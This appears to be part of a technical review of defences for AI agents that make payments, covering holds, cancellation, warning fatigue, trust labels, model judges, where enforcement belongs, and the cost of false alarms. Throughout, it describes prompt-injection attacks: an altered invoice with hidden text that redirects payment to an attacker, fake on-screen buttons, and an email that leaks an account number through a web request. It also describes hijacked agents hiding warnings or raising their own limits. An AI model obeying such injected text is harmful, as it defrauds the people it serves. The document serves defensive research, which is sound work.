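Breckenridge and colleagues proved that approvals require something outside the agent's control. If everything that passes between a woman and her bank goes through a computer that a hijacked agent controls, the agent can read whatever the bank sends her and send whatever she could send in reply. The bank then can't tell the woman and the agent apart, whatever procedure it uses.

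A separate phone solves this only if the bank can tell her phone from a program imitating one. The phone's hardware can provide that proof. She should also register the phone either at a branch or before she gives the agent access to her computer.

A delayed payment goes through if nobody objects, so a hijacked agent gains by blocking the warning. A bank could solve this by starting the delay only when the owner's phone confirms that it has displayed the warning. An owner whose phone was off would have to wait longer for a legitimate payment, but an agent could no longer wait out the delay by hiding her messages.

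### Stopping the agent and stopping its payments

An owner who sees a warning in time may pause her agent. Pausing prevents new requests but does not cancel those the agent has already made. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel company whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the company pauses the agent. The payment may still be waiting at the payment provider and go through minutes later, or it may already have gone through, with only the reply lost.

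Suppose a woman discovers that an attacker has hijacked her agent, which has several payments under way:

| Payment (invented case) | If she only pauses the agent | What a cancel button should do |
|---|---|---|
| $900, on hold at the bank until tomorrow | Leaves tomorrow | Cancel it |
| $200, already sent to a payment provider | May still go through | Ask the provider to cancel it and confirm the outcome |
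| $60, scheduled at the bank for next week | Leaves next week | Suspend it until she has checked it |
| Any payment the agent has not yet requested | Does not happen | Block it |

Nandi and colleagues worked out what a payment service needs to do before it can tell her that no more money will leave. It must record every payment before allowing it, and it must be able to stop accepting new ones. Let R be the set of recorded payments that can still go through (not the response time used elsewhere). Once the service accepts no new payments, R can only shrink, as each payment either goes through or is permanently cancelled. No further money can leave once

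R = ∅,

that is, once the set is empty. Pausing the agent does not empty it. Sending a cancellation request is not enough either, because the provider may already be making the payment. The service has to wait until the provider confirms the outcome.

She also needs to know which payments went through. If the provider's reply about the hotel payment got lost, R can be empty while she is still unsure whether that payment went through. The service must then check with the provider before it can give her a complete list.

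The researchers checked their proof by computer and tested a working version of the service with a simulated payment provider. In 96 of 864 test sequences, the service could not determine a payment's status, and it correctly did not report that everything was closed. The guarantee depends on every payment going through the service. If the agent can also use a card saved at an online shop, the cancel button doesn't cover purchases there.

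A hold makes cancelling more reliable because the bank still has the $900 and can cancel the payment without waiting for another company to respond.

### Too many warnings

Owners who receive many harmless warnings may stop reading them. In the experiment by Markert and colleagues, 5 per cent of the people warned about a false login said they were tired of such messages. Another 13 per cent described a spontaneous reaction, such as not thinking much about it, which the researchers suspect may also reflect fatigue. The experiment did not vary the number of warnings, so we cannot tell from it how much fatigue mattered. Only 9 per cent of participants wanted a notice of every login, and 60 per cent wanted one for logins from a new device. Bursztein and colleagues advised providers to send few notices, so that users recognise them as important.

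Attackers already exploit fatigue with login requests by sending one after another to the account owner's phone until she approves one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts a check in which she compares two codes and taps to approve. She must instead transfer a code between her devices, which is harder to do without thinking. NIST also recommends limiting the number of requests a service can send to a phone.

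Fatigue is an even bigger problem for delays, because the attacker gets the money if a tired owner does nothing. A hijacked agent could also request dozens of ordinary payments to hide the fraudulent one. A bank could limit how many payments an agent can have on hold and block further requests until the owner has reviewed the held payments.

Sending fewer warnings helps too. Suppose a woman's agent makes 40 payments a month, of which two go to new payees, and an attacker hijacks it once in two years. If her bank warns her about every payment, she gets 960 harmless notices over those two years. If it warns her only about new payees, she gets 48. She may well read two notices a month carefully, but probably not 40.

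## What should start a delay when an agent acts inside a legitimate session

Suppose a bakery owner lets an AI agent use her email and business bank account. Her flour supplier emails an invoice every month, usually for about $2,400. One month an attacker gets into the supplier's mailbox and sends her the invoice with his own account number in place of the supplier's. She tells the agent to pay the flour bill. The agent opens the email, copies the account number and requests the payment in a session she opened herself.

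A hold would give her time to phone the supplier, but only if something starts it. Most of the triggers that companies use today would not:

| Trigger | Example | When a hijacked agent acts in a legitimate session | The flour invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed credentials | Exchanges lock withdrawals after a password change | Rarely fires, because the agent has no need to change them | Does not fire |
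| New destination | Gemini's seven-day wait for a new address | Fires, unless someone approved the destination earlier | Fires |
| Unfamiliar place or device | Apple's one-hour delay away from familiar locations | Usually does not fire, because the owner opened the session | Does not fire |
| Unusual amount | Singapore's hold when more than half of a large balance leaves in a day | Fires only for large or rapid losses | Does not fire |
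| Another organisation's signal | Mozambican banks' check for a recent SIM change | A SIM check does not fire, but a report from another victim's bank could | Fires only if someone has already reported the account |

Nobody has broken into the baker's account, and the amount is ordinary. Only the account number is wrong.

The attacker could also hide an instruction in the invoice. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for agents, describes a legitimate-looking invoice whose hidden text makes an agent replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. One of its controls is to have a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

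### A recipient the owner has never paid

A bank can hold any payment to an account the customer has never paid before. It has to compare account numbers, not names, because an altered invoice still carries the supplier's name.

This rule catches the flour invoice. The notice should show the baker what has changed, for example that her 14 earlier payments to this supplier went to an account ending in 3081 and this one would go to an account ending in 7742. If it shows only the supplier's name and $2,400, she will probably let the payment through.

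The rule misses attacks that use a familiar recipient. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a test agent whose user sometimes asks it to email Lily. In another task the user asks it only to delete a calendar event, but hidden text tells it to email Lily. A list of approved recipients either includes her and lets the attack through, or leaves her out and blocks the emails the user asked for. A dishonest contractor whom the baker paid last year could likewise get her agent to pay him again without triggering a hold.

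False alarms come from new suppliers and from existing ones that really have changed banks. A small business might have a few a month.

### A change to the agent's own limits, permissions or alerts

Suppose the baker's agent can spend $500 a day without asking her. To pay the altered invoice, a hijacked agent would first have to raise that limit. It might also turn off the bank's alerts or give itself access to her savings.

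The delay should apply to any change that gives the agent more power or the owner less warning. Changes in the other direction can take effect at once, because an owner who is worried about her agent should be able to cut its limit to zero without waiting. Exchanges delay switching off an allowlist for the same reason.

The trigger misses any attack that needs only the powers the agent already has. If the baker has already allowed payments of up to $3,000, the agent can pay the false invoice without changing a setting.

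Delaying changes to an agent's limits rarely disrupts legitimate work. Most people would change those limits when they set the agent up and only occasionally afterwards, so even a 24-hour wait would cause them little trouble. A business might still have to pay an unexpectedly large bill before the wait ended, but the owner could make that payment herself.

### An action outside the task

The agent's software can also compare each action with what the user asked for. If the baker asks for a summary of the morning's emails and the agent starts a payment, something has probably gone wrong.

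Errico proposes measuring how far an action has drifted in meaning from the original request, and giving extra scrutiny to actions beyond a certain distance. This comparison can also clear an action that looks dangerous by itself, such as deleting database records when the user has just asked the agent to clean up her test data.

A stricter method is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The software might turn the baker's request into three steps: find the latest flour invoice, extract the account number and amount, and pay. Hidden text in the email can't add a fourth step, such as forwarding her bank statement.

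But the plan already includes the payment to the attacker. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks that introduce new actions from attacks that supply false data to an approved action, and the altered invoice supplies false data. False data can also decide which of several approved paths an agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), fake buttons on a screen lead an agent to choose a dangerous path that its plan allows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends fixed plans to groups of agents and finds the same weakness.

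Vague requests cause false alarms. If the baker says "deal with the emails from my suppliers", nobody can write the plan until the agent has read the emails. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent hijacking, and found that 44 per cent of the banking tasks depended on information the agent had not yet seen. A rule that delayed every unplanned action would interrupt many of these tasks.

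### A detail that came from untrusted content

The most precise sign of trouble in the flour payment is that the account number came from an email rather than from the baker, who decided to pay.

Software can keep track of this by labelling data. When a piece of information arrives, the software marks it as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, and the body of an email is not. Anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Before the agent acts, ordinary code checks the labels on the details that matter:

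| Detail of the payment | Where the agent got it | Label | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay the flour bill | The baker's request | Trusted | Nothing |
| Account number | The email | Untrusted | Starts a hold |
| Amount | The email | Untrusted | Compares it with earlier bills |
| Payment reference | The email | Untrusted | Nothing, since it cannot redirect the money |

Language models complicate this because the email could influence anything a model writes after reading it, so the software would have to mark all of that output as untrusted. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using two models. The planning model sees the baker's request but never the email. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email in isolation and puts the account number in a variable (a named container). The planning model can then order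 a payment to that account without seeing the number. The label stays attached to the variable until the payment.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, also hides untrusted data in variables. Its rules can treat each detail differently, for example by requiring a message's recipient, but not its text, to be trusted.

The protection is strong, but it stops the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. But with no attack under way, enforcing those rules cut the share of banking tasks completed from 98.8 per cent to 52.5 per cent. Many of these failures were intended, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With a stronger model, the agent completed more tasks under FIDES, but still fewer than the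 rules allowed.

When Sequeira and Iqbal tested CaMeL, it blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks but let the agent complete only 31 per cent of honest tasks. Their own system, Agent-Sentry, checks where each detail of an action came from and compares the action with patterns from earlier honest runs. On the same tests, using runs it had not seen, its rule-based version blocked 93.2 per cent of attacks and allowed 87.1 per cent of honest runs.

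These systems mostly refuse an action when they find a problem. A security delay could use the same labels but let the action go ahead later, so a false alarm would delay the owner's task instead of making it fail.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measured how much labels could reduce interruptions. They counted the approvals an agent would need to complete AgentDojo's tasks when nobody was attacking it. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. An agent that also knew the rules and planned around them needed slightly fewer.

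Their agent can also ask its user to approve a document once instead of approving every action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval replaces ten. This would be a mistake for the flour invoice, because approving the email would also mark the attacker's account number as trusted. Asking the baker about the account number alone would be safer.

The trigger misses a false number that reaches the agent from a trusted source. If the baker copies the altered number into her request, the software treats it as coming from her. If the agent saved the number in its notes in March without the label, the number may look trusted in April.

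If a bank held every payment whose account number came from untrusted content, false alarms would be frequent, because most genuine invoices arrive by email with an account number on them. In Sequeira and Iqbal's tests, the shopping and software-development agents had more false alarms than most of the others, since their legitimate work often uses details from outside content. A bank can avoid most of these alarms by holding such a payment only if the customer has also never paid that account before. An ordinary monthly invoice then goes through without delay, while one altered to show a new account number is held.

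The software also needs a reliable record of where each detail came from. Agent-Sentry has the agent report these sources and checks its answers against the text it has read, which makes a false report less likely but still possible. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a separate software layer that keeps its own record. Before an important action, this layer traces every input to its origin and gives the action the trust level of its least trusted input. Because the layer keeps the record, a hijacked agent cannot make a payment look safe by leaving the email off the list of sources.

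### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

All these triggers can be fixed rules, but a company can also have a second AI model judge each action. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, does both. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is labelled always irreversible, but scrolls without asking because scrolling is never irreversible. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a model decides whether to ask.

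On a bank's website, the agent pays the flour invoice by clicking a button. The fixed label is the same for this click as for a harmless one, so the user's protection depends on the model.

Errico's AARM specification sorts actions by how much context is needed to judge them. Some are forbidden whatever the reason, such as deleting a company's main database. Some are normally allowed but blocked if they don't fit the user's request, and others are normally blocked but allowed if they do. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, the system defers the action. Errico's example is an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period, which could be legitimate or an attack.

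The flour payment would be a good candidate for deferral, because the baker asked for it but the account number has changed. A deferral holds the action until the system has more information or a person steps in, whereas a security delay has a fixed end.

Ghosh tested both approaches on the same simulated wallet. The fixed rule was an allowlist, and the judge was Claude Opus 5.5:

| Five transactions of each type | Allowlist | Model as judge |
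|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid to the attacker | Stopped 5 | Stopped 3 |
| Payment to an address resembling a real payee's | Stopped 5 | Stopped 3 |
| Trade that lets others manipulate the price | Stopped 0 | Stopped 5 |
| Honest trade at a place not on the list | Allowed 0 | Allowed 5 |

Five transactions of each type are too few for precise rates, but the pattern makes sense. The allowlist can flag an unknown payee with a simple lookup. The judge can flag a risky trade with a familiar partner and allow a sensible one with a new partner.

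A judge's performance also depends on how its developers phrase its instructions. With carefully tuned instructions, Sequeira and Iqbal's judge allowed 98 per cent of honest runs and blocked 95.4 per cent of attacks. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed 82 per cent of honest runs and blocked 75.5 per cent of attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal use the judge only for cases that their other checks can't settle, and they warn that it won't reliably detect a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

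A hold doesn't require the software to settle that question. The baker can phone the supplier on a number she already has and ask whether its bank details have changed, which a careful judge might never learn from the email alone.

The safest way to combine a model with fixed rules is to let the model start or lengthen a hold but never cancel one that a rule has started. An attacker who fools the model then still can't cancel the rule's hold, but the model's false alarms add to those from the rules.

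### Who should enforce the delay

The agent's maker, the owner's phone or computer, and the bank each have different information about the flour payment:

| | Agent's maker | Phone or computer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's original request | Available | Available only if she typed it there | Not available |
| Origin of the account number | Available if the software tracks it | Rarely available | Not available |
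| Her past payments | Available only through the agent | Rarely available | Available |
| Control over every payment from the account | No | No | Yes |

The agent's maker is best placed to detect the problem, but a delay inside the agent may be easy to avoid. If the software delays only payments made through a special payment tool, the agent may be able to pay through the bank's website instead. Errico argues against relying on the model to enforce security, because attackers can manipulate it, and recommends enforcing the rules where an action reaches an outside system.

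A phone or computer can restrict every program that runs on it, including an agent that tries to get around its maker's tool. But it may be unable to identify what a click on a bank's page does, and it can't control an agent that runs on its maker's servers.

The bank should therefore enforce the delay, because every payment from the account must go through the bank, whichever program requests it. Ghosh's guard is in the same position in a cryptocurrency wallet, because it holds the key that signs transactions.

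The maker could send the bank a label with each payment giving the source of the account number, such as an email. This would work like the Mozambican SIM check, where one company's records start another company's delay. The bank should treat an unlabeled number as untrusted, because otherwise a hijacked agent could avoid the hold by leaving the label off. Even a label that marked the number as trusted shouldn't cancel the bank's own hold on a new payee, because some makers will track data badly.

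A payment service can also hold money until the buyer has received something. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent's payment waits until the seller's order system reports delivery. If no report arrives in time, the buyer can take the money back. That would help the baker if the attacker could not falsely report a flour delivery. But the design relies on truthful reports from sellers' systems, and nobody has published results from using it.

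### How many honest actions wait for each attack caught

Hijackings are probably rare compared with honest actions, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many needless holds. Let h be the share of actions that come from hijacked agents, d the share of those that the trigger catches, and f the share of honest actions that it holds by mistake. The number of honest actions held for each attack caught is

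((1 − h) × f) / (h × d).

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers with agents, and each agent takes ten actions a day. That makes a million actions, of which ten come from hijacked agents. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Trigger | Attacks caught (d) | Honest actions held (f) | Attacks held per day | Honest actions held per day | Honest actions held per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
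| Every action | 100% | 100% | 10 | 999,990 | about 100,000 |
| Model's judgement | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | about 50,000 | about 5,300 |
| New payee | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | about 5,000 | about 625 |
| New payee and untrusted account number | 70% | 0.05% | 7 | about 500 | about 71 |

An average customer would face a needless hold every other day if the model's judgement were the trigger, and about every 200 days with the combined trigger. The combined trigger misses more attacks, but the customer is much more likely to look carefully at the holds she does get.

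Reducing false alarms helps far more here than improving detection. Catching every attack with the combined trigger would lower the last figure only from 71 to 50, while doubling the trigger's false-alarm rate would raise it to 143.

Holding an attack prevents it only if the owner sees the warning and acts in time. If she does so in half the cases, the combined trigger holds about 143 honest actions for each theft it prevents.

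Published error rates would produce many holds at this scale. In Sequeira and Iqbal's larger test, the better-performing version of Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked 3.6 per cent of honest runs and missed 3.2 per cent of attacks. At those rates, if one run in 100,000 were hijacked, it would block about 3,700 honest runs for each attack it caught. A run typically contains about two actions that change something, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the table. It still suggests that a system can look accurate in a test with hundreds of attacks but be too disruptive when attacks are rare.

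The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the payment can wait. Most invoices allow days or weeks for payment. If the baker's agent submits each one a few days before it is due, a 24-hour hold on a payment to a new supplier does her almost no harm.

Some payments are due before anyone can check them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, calculate how much could go to the wrong place in that case. In their example, an agent has to make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The owner has approved one alternative recipient for each, but only one payment may actually switch to its alternative. Suppose the 12-unit payment is the one that should switch, and an attacker controls the agent:

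- If the bank caps the total sent to alternative recipients at 12 units, he can send the large payment to its old recipient and all three small ones to their alternatives. All 24 units go to the wrong place.
- If the bank instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, he can misdirect the large payment and one small one, or 16 units.
- If every payment can wait for a trusted check of which one should switch, none goes to the wrong place.

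A bank could therefore hold the payments that can wait and limit how many urgent ones go to changed accounts.

### Leaks of data

Holds are much less useful against leaks, because almost any outgoing message or web request can carry private information, and few can wait. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up its user's account number and then reads an email with a hidden instruction to open a web address containing that number.

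A better defence is to withdraw the agent's ability to send information before it reads anything untrusted. In Dongol's example, the agent loses the ability to open web pages when it opens the email. The hidden text can still make the agent try to open one, but the request fails. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that, for agents with a fixed plan, this prevents hidden instructions from leaking anything the task would not have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single action, and requires that the agent never regain the withdrawn abilities during the task.

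The timing of the block on sending determines what an attacker can steal. If the agent can still send after reading the email and looking up the account number, the attacker can get the number before the block takes effect. Blocking sending after the agent reads the email but before the lookup still doesn't protect anything the agent already had in memory.

This would be awkward for the baker's agent, which may need to answer the supplier after reading the invoice. Costa and colleagues' labels offer a more flexible rule. Each piece of data carries a list of people who may read it, and a message can go out only if all its recipients are on the list. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both can receive the result. The agent could ask the supplier about the invoice but could not attach the baker's bank statement. Someone who sees which actions the agent takes may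 still infer a little from them.

An email provider could hold a few of an agent's messages, such as a first email to an unfamiliar address that includes an attachment, much as a bank holds a first payment to a new payee. If the baker releases the email early, her approval should cover only that exact message. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval allows the agent to send any one message. The hijacked agent uses it to send out her private data and never sends her reply.
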